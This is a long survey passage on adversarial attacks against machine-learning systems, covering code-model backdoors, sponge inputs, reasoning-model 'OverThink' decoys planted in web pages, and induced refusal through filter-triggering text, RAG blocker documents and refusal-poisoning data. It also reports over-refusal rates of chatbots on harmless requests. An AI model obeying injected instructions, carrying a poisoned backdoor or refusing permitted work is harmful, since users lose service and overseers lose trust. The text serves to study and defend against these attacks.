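Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%. But an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger does get many attempts. The file path worked just as well when the exact path had never appeared in the training data. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests, although that figure comes from a single training run.

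Hu and colleagues point out that the attacker can rewrite the script at any time without touching the model. The script might copy the user's files to the attacker one week, and delete them or quietly change the figures in a spreadsheet the next. These would be violations of privacy, availability and integrity (in the older sense of unauthorised modification), all through the same backdoor. The violation depends on what the attacker uses the backdoor to do, so in this case one could not identify it even from a complete record of the training data and the model's weights.

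## Sponge inputs that use up time and energy

A classifier can also fail its users by being slow. Barreno and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2010 but expected little from it, as they did from exploratory availability attacks in general. An ordinary flood of traffic can overwhelm any server, whether or not it uses machine learning.

Their one example of overloading the learned component itself involved spam with pictures. Some filters searched attached images for advertisements, which took much longer than checking text. An attacker could send such a filter so many images that other mail would arrive late or not at all, but this would still require a lot of email. Ten years later, *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed how to make a model do far more work on each input.

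### Why one input costs more than another

A sponge input makes a model use as much time or energy as possible, and it need not be any longer than an ordinary input. This is partly because a language model splits text into pieces called tokens and has to process each one, and texts of the same length can produce different numbers of tokens. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens. With one letter mistyped it becomes seven, and the 16 characters "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" become 16.

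The length of the output matters even more, because a translation model runs the network once for each token it produces, until it produces a marker that ends the text. An input that leads to a translation ten times as long therefore needs ten times as many runs.

The third source of extra energy use is the hardware. Many networks replace negative values with zeros as they compute, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces few zeros cancels some of that saving.

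To find sponges for language models, Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a pool of random texts.
2. Run each text through the model and measure the time or energy it takes.
3. Keep the most expensive 10%.
4. Make new texts by joining the left part of one to the right part of another, and change some words at random.
5. Go back to step 2.

The attacker only needs to measure how long the model takes to respond. For images, an attacker who has the model's weights can instead use a gradient search, adjusting the pixels to increase the size of the values in every layer, which tends to leave fewer zeros. This doesn't work directly on text, because words can't change by tiny amounts.

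The table gives the cost of random and sponge texts as a multiple of the cost of natural text of the same length, measured on a graphics processor:

| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 15 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
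| English to German | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |

On the pronoun task, random characters already used so many resources that an attacker could do damage without any search. On the German translator, nearly all of the increase came from the search. Sponges also worked on models they weren't made for, but much less well. Those found on one translator made three others use 1.6 to 3.3 times as much time or energy as natural text, compared with 26 to 43 times on the original.

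Sponge inputs had little effect on image classifiers. These models scale every picture to the same size and give one label, so the attacker can only reduce the number of zeros among the network's activations. This raised energy use by 1% to 3% in a simulated chip. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later derived simpler attacks on image models with a similar effect that take a fraction of the computing time to prepare.

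Shumailov and colleagues also tried the genetic search on Microsoft's Azure translation service, knowing only how long it took to answer. They limited each request to 50 characters. Natural text took about 1 millisecond on average, while the worst sponges took up to 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The ratio is so large partly because natural text takes so little time, but 6 seconds is still a long time to spend translating 50 characters.

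### Adding time to the cost function

A sponge can do its damage without causing a single error. Its own text may be gibberish with no right translation, and everybody else's translations may be perfect but late. The Berkeley cost *C(x, f(x), y)* takes no account of time, so if it penalises only errors, the total is zero. The obvious repair is to add terms for time and energy:

```
total cost = sum over all requests of [ C(x, f(x), y) + k · delay + m · energy ]
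```

Here *k* is the cost of each second of delay, and *m* is the cost of each unit of energy. The delay includes time spent in a queue, so it depends on other people's requests as well as on *x*.

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, a new request arrives every second, and an ordinary request takes half a second, so nobody has to wait. Then a sponge arrives that takes 15 seconds, 30 times as long. The next request waits 14 seconds, the one after that 13.5 seconds, and so on until the server catches up. The sponge delays 28 other requests by a combined 203 seconds. All the answers are correct, so the original cost is still zero, but the extended cost rises by 203*k* for the other users alone.

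| Share of requests that are sponges | Work arriving each second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 seconds | No queue |
| 1 in 100 | 0.645 seconds | After each sponge, 28 requests wait about 7 seconds on average |
| 1 in 20 | 1.225 seconds | The queue gets 13.5 minutes longer every hour |

Above about 1 in 29, work arrives faster than the server can process it, and the queue grows until the attack ends.

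Many language model servers instead process a batch of requests together, producing one token for each in turn, and admit a new request as soon as another finishes. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested such a server with room for 16 requests at once. Even when half to three quarters of the requests came from an attacker trying to produce endless output, ordinary users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. The attacker's requests occupied some of the places for a long time, but short requests kept passing through the others.

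This protection depends on the server having free memory. The server has to store intermediate results for every token of every running request, and once its memory is full, new requests must wait. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that fills the memory with long outputs and then adds small requests, so that the server repeatedly suspends running requests and later has to restore or redo their work. The attacker can judge how full the memory is by timing the tokens of a short test request. The attack made ordinary users wait 75 to 742 times as long for their first token. The queue in the example is therefore realistic for a batching server too, but only after the attacker has used up the memory that all users share.

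### Sponge poisoning

An attacker who can interfere with training doesn't need to send any sponges. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, use the scenario from *BadNets*, in which a customer outsources the training of an image classifier and then checks its accuracy. The outside company trains it to

```
minimise   sum of loss(x, y) over all examples − λ · sum of E(x) over the attacker's examples
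```

where *E(x)* approximates the number of units in the network with a non-zero output, and λ sets the strength of the attack. The first term keeps the model accurate. The second makes it produce fewer zeros, so a chip that skips zeros has less to skip. The measure that Shumailov and colleagues had used for images didn't work here, because it made the non-zero values larger without making them more numerous.

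On a collection of celebrity photos, the attack made one network use 1.57 times as much energy, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 77.1% to 79.7%. Before the attack, skipping zeros cut the network's energy use to 63% of what it would otherwise have been; afterward, the figure was 98%. The attack can only cancel this saving, so it could not have raised the network's energy use by more than a factor of about 1.6, and it would do little on hardware that doesn't skip zeros. The energy figures also come from a simulated chip.

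Cinà, Demontis and colleagues use the Berkeley terms and call the attack causative, although the attacker tampers with the training steps, not the data. The attack is also indiscriminate, because every ordinary picture takes more time and energy to process. A customer who suspects the attack can reverse the sign of λ and train the model further to bring the zeros back, but customers who outsource training often do so because they can't afford to do it themselves.

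### Answers that don't end

Asking a chatbot to write "Hello" 16,000 times is a crude way to use up computing time, and it usually fails. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 125 requests of this kind, and the average answer stayed below 2,000 tokens. They found that the length of a model's longest answers depends on the longest answers in its fine-tuning data.

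They used this to get round the limit by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on nine ordinary examples and one very long repetitive one, which cost less than a dollar. The model's answers to requests for repetition grew from an average of 489 tokens to 16,384, the most the service allowed. Its answers to other questions kept their length and quality.

An attacker who controls all of fine-tuning can add a trigger. Gao and colleagues trained open models to avoid the token that ends an answer whenever a request contained the phrase "in 2025 year". With the trigger, the average answer of one Llama 2 model grew from 135 tokens to 16,384. They also trained agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, to get stuck. One kind wrote programs with an infinite loop, and another ran a command that makes the computer wait for 99,999 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. Waiting uses hardly any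 energy, so this second attack counts almost entirely as delay in the extended cost function.

### Longer hidden reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, often in text the user can't see. They can be wasteful even without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they may produce long, repetitive reasoning for a sum as simple as 2 + 3.

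In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this by planting decoy problems in web pages that a chatbot reads to answer a question, with an instruction that gave the model a reason to solve the decoy first. The hardest problems weren't the best decoys, since three models used about 21,000 tokens on average to solve a Sudoku but only about 9,000 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues think that puzzles with many small, easily checked steps encourage a model to keep checking and going back.

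For most of the tests they used a decision problem with many similar steps. These are the results on FreshQA, a set of factual questions:

| Model | Reasoning tokens, normal page | Reasoning tokens, page with decoy | Accuracy, normal page | Accuracy, page with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 76% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 89% | 87% |
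| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 84% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 78% | 83% |

The paper's largest slowdown, a factor of 46, was for o1 on an easier set of questions. Its reasoning grew from 160 tokens to 7,440, and every answer was still correct. The decoy took about as much reasoning as it had with the harder questions, but the easier questions took less than the harder ones did, so the factor depends heavily on how easy the user's question is.

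Decoys hidden in instruction files also worked on coding agents. They increased reasoning by a factor of 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, and all the finished programs passed their tests. Newer models were no more resistant. In a later version of the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

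Other work looks for better prompts. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) again uses genetic search, this time against reasoning models whose internals the attacker can't see. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports prompts that made ten models write 6.3 to 6.9 times as many tokens as ordinary questions. When Kumar and colleagues tried that method on o1, reasoning grew by a factor of only about 1.1, but they were comparing it with their own attack. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text placed in the physical world where a robot's camera will see it. Most text had little reliable effect. The strongest messages combined a calculation, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a demand for a particular format.

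### Whose requests slow down

The easiest way to judge the specificity of these attacks is to ask whose requests are affected. Draining the battery of one person's phone is targeted, while filling a server's memory is indiscriminate because it slows down everyone who uses the server. Two other attacks fall between these two. The poisoned GPT-4o kept generating text only when someone asked for repetition, and a decoy on a web page affects only questions that lead a chatbot to that page.

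Counting the attacker's inputs would give a different result. In the queue example, a single sponge delayed 28 requests from other people that the attacker had neither chosen nor seen. The flooded inbox in the 2010 article posed the same problem, and Barreno and colleagues dealt with it by counting inboxes instead of messages.

Kumar and colleagues describe two versions of their decoy that an attacker can choose between. One is a general template that fits any page, so it takes little effort to spread widely but is easy to recognise. The other is worked into the facts on one particular page. This takes more effort, so they recommend it for pages that many people's chatbots will read, where an attack on a single page can still affect many users.

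### Limits and what they cost

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, compare sponge attacks to older denial-of-service attacks in which a short, carefully chosen input forces a program down its slowest path. Ordinary remedies for denial of service include limiting how many requests each customer can send, how long an answer can be and how much anyone can spend. But they point out that limits on the number or size of requests do little against sponge attacks, because the attacker increases the work per request.

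Limiting the computation itself is more promising. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much time or energy natural inputs need and stopping any computation that goes well beyond that. This should protect a battery well, but legitimate requests also vary enormously in how much computation they need. The decoy made o1 use about 7,000 tokens on a simple factual question, while solving a Sudoku for a real user takes about 20,000. Any fixed limit that stops the decoy would therefore stop the Sudoku too, and the user may have to pay for an empty answer. Providers have mostly raised their limits instead. Gao and colleagues note that the longest answer OpenAI allowed rose from 4,096 tokens with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16,384 with GPT-4o, which helps people who want long answers but also increases how much an attacker can waste.

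Kumar and colleagues propose setting the token limit from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside content. If a factual question got 2,000 tokens, the decoy could make o1 do at most about 3.5 times its usual work. This would be less fair to someone who asks for help with "the puzzle on this page", since the question doesn't show how hard the puzzle is.

They also tested a filter that removes irrelevant text from a page before the reasoning model processes it. The filter stopped the decoys woven into the facts, but it also removed some of the facts and cut accuracy by roughly half. With the general template, accuracy fell to zero and the extra reasoning remained. Three commercial or open-source detectors of malicious prompts flagged nothing, presumably because a maths problem looks harmless.

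Spending limits work best when the attacker pays. Someone who fills a server's memory through a paid account has to buy the tokens, which is why Wang and colleagues tried to make their attack cheaper. With a decoy on a web page, the company that runs the chatbot pays, often while charging its users a flat fee. A large bill alone doesn't keep anyone from using the chatbot, but if the company sets a monthly limit and decoys use it up, the chatbot stops for everyone and the attack causes a loss of availability.

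In some systems even a short delay is too long. Gu, Gao and colleagues point out that a car that detects a pedestrian one second late may in effect have failed to detect them. Cutting off the computation doesn't help if the car then has no result to act on, so Shumailov and colleagues suggest a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the lane and alerting the driver.

The fallback can also change the type of violation. Suppose a spam filter stops checking an email after ten seconds. If it holds back emails it hasn't finished checking, an attacker who overloads it can block legitimate mail, which is an availability violation. If it delivers them, a spammer can get an advertisement into the inbox by adding an attachment that takes too long to check. This false negative is an integrity violation.

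## Induced over-refusal

Many chatbots have a safety filter that works much like a spam filter. The filter, often a separate model, checks each request before it reaches the chatbot and labels it safe or unsafe. The chatbot is also trained to refuse harmful requests, so every request has to pass two classifiers. If either one rejects a harmless request, the result is a false positive, usually called over-refusal, which makes the chatbot slightly less available to the user.

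### Refusals without an attacker

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for six recent models on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 such requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 turned away 23.6% of them. Its filter blocked 17.4%, and the model itself refused 6.2%. The other five models refused between 7.0% and 32.8%. The requests in OR-Bench-Hard are deliberately difficult. On XSTest, an older set of 250, no model turned away more than 2.8%.

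Refusal rates can also be high on ordinary questions in sensitive fields. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). Three other models refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text benchmarks.

Part of the cause resembles the way SpamBayes learns to associate individual words with spam. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, so the model learns to associate refusal with the harmless wording in those requests as well as the harmful part. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 requests from people defending computer networks in an authorised competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent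 requests without them. Filters can have the same weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a filter called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three.

### Short text that sets off a filter

An attacker can exploit this by adding text to other people's requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, consider a user whose software wraps each request *u* in a fixed template *t* before sending it to the chatbot. The attacker changes the template to *t'* so that, for as many harmless requests as possible, the filter *f* gives

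```
before the attack:   f(u with t)  = safe
after the attack:    f(u with t') = unsafe
```

Pasting in a request for bomb-making instructions would work, but anyone who opened the template would notice it. The researchers therefore search for something shorter and more obscure:

1. Start with an openly harmful request that sets off the filter when added to harmless ones.
2. Replace or delete some of its tokens.
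3. Discard versions that no longer block enough requests. From the rest, keep the one that best combines effectiveness, brevity and a meaning unlike the original's.
4. Go back to step 2.

An attacker who has the filter's weights can use them to choose promising replacements in step 2. Otherwise the attacker tries random changes and watches the responses. These are the results when the text goes at the end of the request:

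| Model under attack | What the attacker can see | Average length of the added text | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, English words only | The weights | 30 characters | 97.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, no openly toxic words | The weights | 49 characters | 97.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only the responses | 12 characters | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only the responses | 14 characters | 52.7% |
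| GPT-4o | Only the responses | 16 characters | 15.5% |

The third version of Llama Guard, Meta's series of open safety filters, was easier to attack than the first. Text optimised against the third version also caused the two earlier versions and Vicuna, an open chatbot, to block between 28% and 66% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o blocked only 0.7%. Two existing defences weakened the attack, but they also made the filter miss more than 70% of harmful requests and flag more than 10% of harmless ones.

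The attacker must still get the text into the template, either through a software flaw or by tricking the user into downloading a malicious template. An attacker who can rewrite files on the user's computer could usually do more harm in other ways. Zhang and colleagues argue that blocked requests attract less suspicion than a program that stops working.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of access by using pictures. The attacker posts harmless-looking photos online and waits for people to upload them to a chatbot or an image editor. Faint changes to each photo make a filter's internal representation of it resemble those of a range of violent or sexual images. When no pixel was changed by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255, four filters flagged between 76% and 86% of realistic requests that included the altered photos, compared with almost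 none when the requests included the originals.

The attacker can also choose which category of harm the filter reports. Llama Guard's vision model labeled harmless photos "violent crimes" about 81% of the time when the attacker wanted that label, so the attack can be error-specific as well as a denial of service. The attacker needs the filter's weights, and photos made for one filter triggered another at most 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues consider this low transfer rate an advantage for a company that wants to disrupt a competitor's service without harming its own.

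Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives developers a string that makes Claude refuse, so they can test how their software handles refusals. The security researcher Nick Frichette pointed out that the string could also arrive in a web page, a log file or a shared chat, which he described as a risk in how applications handle untrusted text. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr describes putting the string in web pages to keep Claude away from a website, although Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one. In *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom (2026), apparently an AI agent writing about itself, reported that someone had put the string on its Wikipedia talk page and that every scheduled run ended when it fetched the page.

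The string could keep causing refusals after the page was gone, because applications resend the earlier conversation with each new request. According to zabuqasem's *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, Anthropic has since patched the behaviour. These cases are awkward to call "false positives", because Claude correctly recognised a string it was supposed to stop at, but the person who had asked about the page still got no answer.

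### Documents that block one question

Companies often connect a language model to a searchable collection of documents, such as customer reviews or internal reports. The system finds the documents most similar to a question, typically five or so, and the model answers from them. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes an attack that adds a single "blocker" document to the collection so that the model declines to answer one chosen question. A restaurant owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary.

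The blocker starts with a copy of the question, which makes the document similar enough for the system to retrieve it. The rest begins as a row of 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the attacker picks one position at random, tries 32 different tokens there, and asks the system the question with each one. The attacker keeps the version that brings the answer closest to a chosen refusal, such as "I don't know", then moves on to another position. The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries per blocker, which the owner of a small system might well notice.

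The system retrieved the blocker for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for the other questions tested. The model then failed to answer between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before, even though the other retrieved documents still contained the information. The percentage varied with the model, the collection and the chosen refusal.

A simple instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse often worked even better, succeeding up to 90% of the time. But developers already defend against instructions hidden in documents. On Llama 3 8B, one such defence cut the success of the instruction from 55% to 15% while the optimised text went from 35% to 40%. A stronger defence reduced both to 5%. (These figures come from only 20 questions.)

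Optimised blockers are also easy to detect because they look like gibberish. Their average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. When the researchers rephrased the question, the system usually still retrieved the blocker, but the success rate fell to between 2% and 16%. Blockers made for small models stopped larger commercial models from answering in at most 13% of cases.

Shafran and colleagues also found that a model could score well on safety and still be easy to block. Llama 2 7B ranked as the most trustworthy of three similarly sized models on a public benchmark, but it was the most vulnerable to blocking. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a model that refuses readily does give an attacker more ways to trigger a refusal. This explains only some of the refusals, though. A model that answers "I don't know" hasn't classified the question as harmful,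 so the attack can deny an answer without causing a false positive in the strict sense.

### Training data that teaches refusal

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) taught models to refuse questions of every kind. In their method, AutoPoison, the attacker adds "Tell me why you cannot answer the following question:" before an ordinary question and sends it to GPT-3.5. The attacker then removes the added sentence and stores the original question with the refusal as its answer. Each refusal has its own plausible excuse, and the text reads as smoothly as the clean data.

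The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of 52,000 training examples. The resulting models also refused new questions from a different source. One refused to name the largest American state on the grounds that it had no internet access. Using the same stock apology in every poisoned example worked less well by the researchers' measure, which counted only refusals that gave a reason.

Shu and colleagues report that the attack barely changed scores on standard tests, but one of these tests, MMLU, could hardly have shown any damage. It has four options per question, and the clean model scored 25.4%, about what guessing would achieve.

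A developer would probably notice a model that kept refusing requests, unless the refusals appeared only later. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes a way to delay them until the model is quantized, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The attacker first trains the model on AutoPoison's refusals and works out how far each weight can move without changing its quantized value. The attacker then trains the refusals away while staying within those limits. The refusals return when users quantize the model, so users in effect trigger a backdoor themselves. The full-precision version of one small model, Gemma 2B, refused 0.7% of requests, but its quantized versions refused between 26% and 39%. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports similar results for Llama 3.1 8B with another widely used quantization format.

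Refusal data can also target one group, such as men or lawyers. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) combined refusals of requests about the chosen group with normal answers to the same requests about other groups, so that models would learn to react to the group rather than the kind of request. When refusals made up 2% of the data, Llama 2 7B refused 68% of requests about the chosen group. At 12% it refused about 90%, while four models tested at that level refused only around 2% of requests on other topics. In a medical chatbot, poisoning 1% of the data created a 23-percentage-point gap between ethnic groups in how often patients got an answer.

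Newer models may better resist fine-tuning that induces over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10 refusals, after which it refused 57.4% of harmless requests. With 20 examples and a trigger sentence, it refused 77.8%. After the same two attacks, GPT-4o refused 2.3% and 12.5%. Once a model has learned to refuse, the behaviour may be hard to remove. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that refusal backdoors were harder to suppress than other kinds, probably because they use some of the same mechanisms as the refusals that developers want to keep.

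### Blocked answers and blocked mail

The blocker document closely resembles the focused attack on SpamBayes, and general refusal data resembles the dictionary attack:

| | What the attacker plants | When it takes effect | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused attack | Spam with the words of one expected email | After retraining | One email |
| Blocker document | A text containing one expected question | When the system retrieves it | The answer to one question |
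| Dictionary attack | Spam with a whole word list | After retraining | Much of the legitimate mail |
| General refusal data | Ordinary questions with refusals as answers | After fine-tuning | Answers to many kinds of question |

In both narrow attacks, the attacker must predict what the victim will receive or ask. SpamBayes counts words separately, so the focused attack still did damage when the attacker guessed only some of the words in the target email. A blocker requires a more accurate guess, as the experiment with rephrased questions shows. RONI, which tests a filter on a sample of known mail, missed most focused attacks, and a similar test would probably miss blockers too.

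The same test should catch general refusal data if the developer tests the quantized model. A length check would expose dictionary emails but not AutoPoison's examples, which look like any others. But a careful reader could see that AutoPoison's questions deserved answers, whereas the dictionary emails really were spam.

Blockers and inserted text require no retraining, so they are exploratory attacks on availability, which Barreno and colleagues had thought uncommon. A spam filter classifies each email separately, so a hostile message can't affect the result for the next one unless the filter trains on it. A language model processes the user's question together with the other text in its context, so one hostile passage there can affect the answer to any question. The damage is also easier to undo, because deleting the passage from the collection and from any saved conversation restores the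 answer.

Another difference is that the user sees the refusal and can rephrase the question or try a different chatbot, whereas someone whose filter hides a rival's bid may never learn that it arrived. But induced refusals are hard to tell from ordinary ones and can't be fact-checked, so Shafran and colleagues consider them stealthier than false answers. The people whose reviews or reports the attacker suppressed don't see the refusal.

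Whether users can see a safeguard working also depends on the operator. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give users less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling them. As Simon Willison reported in June 2026, the company apologised after an outcry and said it would show users when this safeguard took effect.

### Whether operators loosen their filters

Nelson and colleagues expected victims of the dictionary attack to switch off the spam filter. There is some evidence that operators of language models loosen filters that refuse too much, but it comes from ordinary over-refusal, not from attacks. When Fable 5 appeared, its filters passed flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 news report, describes one outside tester who saw this happen on about 8% of tasks and another who found that nearly all biology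 and cybersecurity questions led to refusals.

Anthropic wrote in its documentation for the next version, Fable 5.1, that it had changed the safeguards to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. On *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments such as computer programs and games, Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%, nearly all because of the cybersecurity filter. The models also differ, so the change in the filter may not account for the whole drop.

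Anthropic adjusted the filter but did not remove it. It kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity, and accepted that the filter would still block some harmless uses. A company with this much control over a filter can correct particular mistakes, whereas the simplest remedy for a SpamBayes user was to stop using SpamBayes.

None of these changes followed a known attack, and there seems to be no documented case of an attacker flooding a safety filter with false positives until its operator stopped using it. The most likely victims would be developers who run an open filter such as Llama Guard themselves and can remove it. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may disable their safety mechanisms, but their experiments measured only how often the filters raised false alarms.

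## What later taxonomies did with the goals

Backdoors, sponge inputs and induced refusals appeared after the Berkeley papers, so later taxonomies had to fit them under the existing goals or add new ones.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, kept integrity, availability and privacy, along with the range from targeted to indiscriminate. They wanted designers to simulate attacks before deploying a classifier, so they turned each goal into a quantity for the attacker to optimise. For an indiscriminate integrity violation, that quantity might be the share of hostile inputs that get through, whereas the Berkeley examples usually required only one success. For a targeted privacy violation, the attacker might minimise the number of queries needed to learn one user's biometric data from the classifier's answers.

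Papernot and colleagues treated privacy as a fourth goal alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. They considered integrity and availability closely related because attackers often pursue both by the same means.

Biggio and Roli returned to the three Berkeley goals in 2018. They also extended the definition of specificity to include the victim, so that a targeted attack singles out particular inputs to reach a particular user or service. They sorted attacks into a grid, with the three goals across the top and the attacker's access (test data or training data) down the side. Two of the six cells, availability attacks on a trained model and privacy attacks through the training data, were empty. Sponge inputs now belong in the first, and the poisoning attack in *Truth Serum* belongs in the second. In their survey of poisoning, Cinà and colleagues still left privacy out of the overview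 because they knew of no poisoning attack that violated it, although *Truth Serum* came out the same year.

The American standards agency NIST has published several versions of its own taxonomy. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was an early draft, which NIST withdrew in 2023. NIST published a full edition in 2024, and Vassilev and colleagues revised it in 2025. NIST's web page for the 2025 edition lists an error on the page where the edition's index of attacks begins, but lists no replacement.

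Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They have no specificity axis, but they still use "targeted" in both of its meanings, applying it to the label in evasion attacks and to the inputs in poisoning attacks.

### Definitions of availability

| Taxonomy | What an availability attack does | What this means in practice |
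|---|---|---|
| Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014 | It "denies legitimate users access" to what the classifier protects | Loss of service, which may come from false positives |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | It tries to "reduce the quality (e.g., confidence or consistency), performance (e.g., speed), or access" | Loss of service, including slow or unreliable answers |
| Biggio and Roli, 2018 | It aims "to compromise the normal system functionalities available to legitimate users" | General loss of accuracy, judging by their examples |
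| Cinà and colleagues, 2022 | It disrupts normal functions, "causing a denial of service for legitimate users" | Loss of service by definition, but loss of accuracy in most examples |
| NIST, 2024 | It "attempts to break down the performance of the model at deployment time" | Mostly general loss of accuracy |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | It aims to "disrupt the ability of other users or processes to obtain timely and reliable access" | Loss of service by definition, but many examples are still losses of accuracy |

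None of these authors define availability by false positives alone, as the 2008 spam paper did.

### Where five attacks belong

| Attack | Biggio, Fumera and Roli | Papernot and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Cinà and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Depends on which errors it causes | Integrity | Availability | Availability | Availability |
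| Backdoors | Silent | Silent | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity; for generative models, also privacy |
| Sponge inputs | Silent | Silent, but slow answers count under availability | Silent | Availability, for sponge poisoning only | Availability |
| Induced refusal | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Not named, but closest to availability |
| Model theft | Not named, but would fit privacy | Confidentiality | Privacy or confidentiality | Silent | Privacy |

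Many of the gaps exist because earlier authors could not classify attacks that had not yet been published. *BadNets* appeared in 2017 and *Sponge Examples* in 2020.

Vassilev and colleagues come closest to induced refusal when they discuss hidden instructions in web pages and documents. They count a chatbot's failure to give helpful output as a loss of availability. In one example, an attacker uses hidden text to tell a chatbot that it isn't allowed to use its search tool. In another, the hidden text makes the chatbot replace letters with lookalike characters, so other software can't process the result. The user loses the service here too, although the chatbot hasn't necessarily refused anything.

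The entries for model theft differ mainly in vocabulary. Tabassi and colleagues treated privacy as a special case of confidentiality, covering only personal information. Vassilev and colleagues instead made privacy the broader term, explaining that researchers already tend to use it for attacks on both models and data.

### Whether lower accuracy is a loss of availability

The disagreement over indiscriminate poisoning is more serious, because authors have put the same attacks under different goals. Papernot et al. list the 2012 attack on support vector machines under integrity, but Cinà et al. and Vassilev et al. list it under availability. An attack by Perdisci et al. adds misleading noise to worm traffic so that Polygraph learns useless signatures. Papernot et al. list this attack under integrity too, and Vassilev et al. list it under availability.

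The argument for treating lost accuracy as an integrity violation is that accuracy measures whether a model's answers are right. A poisoned model may get more answers wrong and still answer every user on time. Papernot and colleagues don't apply this view consistently, because they also describe making a model unreliable as an availability goal. They say that attackers often pursue this goal by poisoning the training data.

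The argument for availability is that a system can respond promptly and still be useless, as a spam filter that assigned labels at random would be. Biggio and Roli therefore ask whether the errors compromise the system's normal operation, but it is hard to decide how many errors are enough. Tabassi and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which an availability violation must make the system's output inaccessible or unusable. Whether an attack violates availability would then depend on how people use the model. A loss of 14 points, as in one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, might be tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photos but not in one that reads road signs.

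Putting all such poisoning under integrity avoids this judgement. But it would also put the dictionary attack on SpamBayes under integrity, even though the victim loses access to legitimate mail.

Oddly, Vassilev and colleagues' examples of availability poisoning include an attack that is an integrity violation in the Berkeley scheme. The target is a detector that protects industrial equipment. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, so that the detector later misses real attacks and lets hostile inputs through.

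The contractor who blocks a rival's bid presents the opposite problem. Vassilev and colleagues put poisoning aimed at a few inputs under integrity. So do Cinà and colleagues, who add that it preserves the system's availability for legitimate users. The person waiting for the bid would probably not call the system available, since the bid never arrives.

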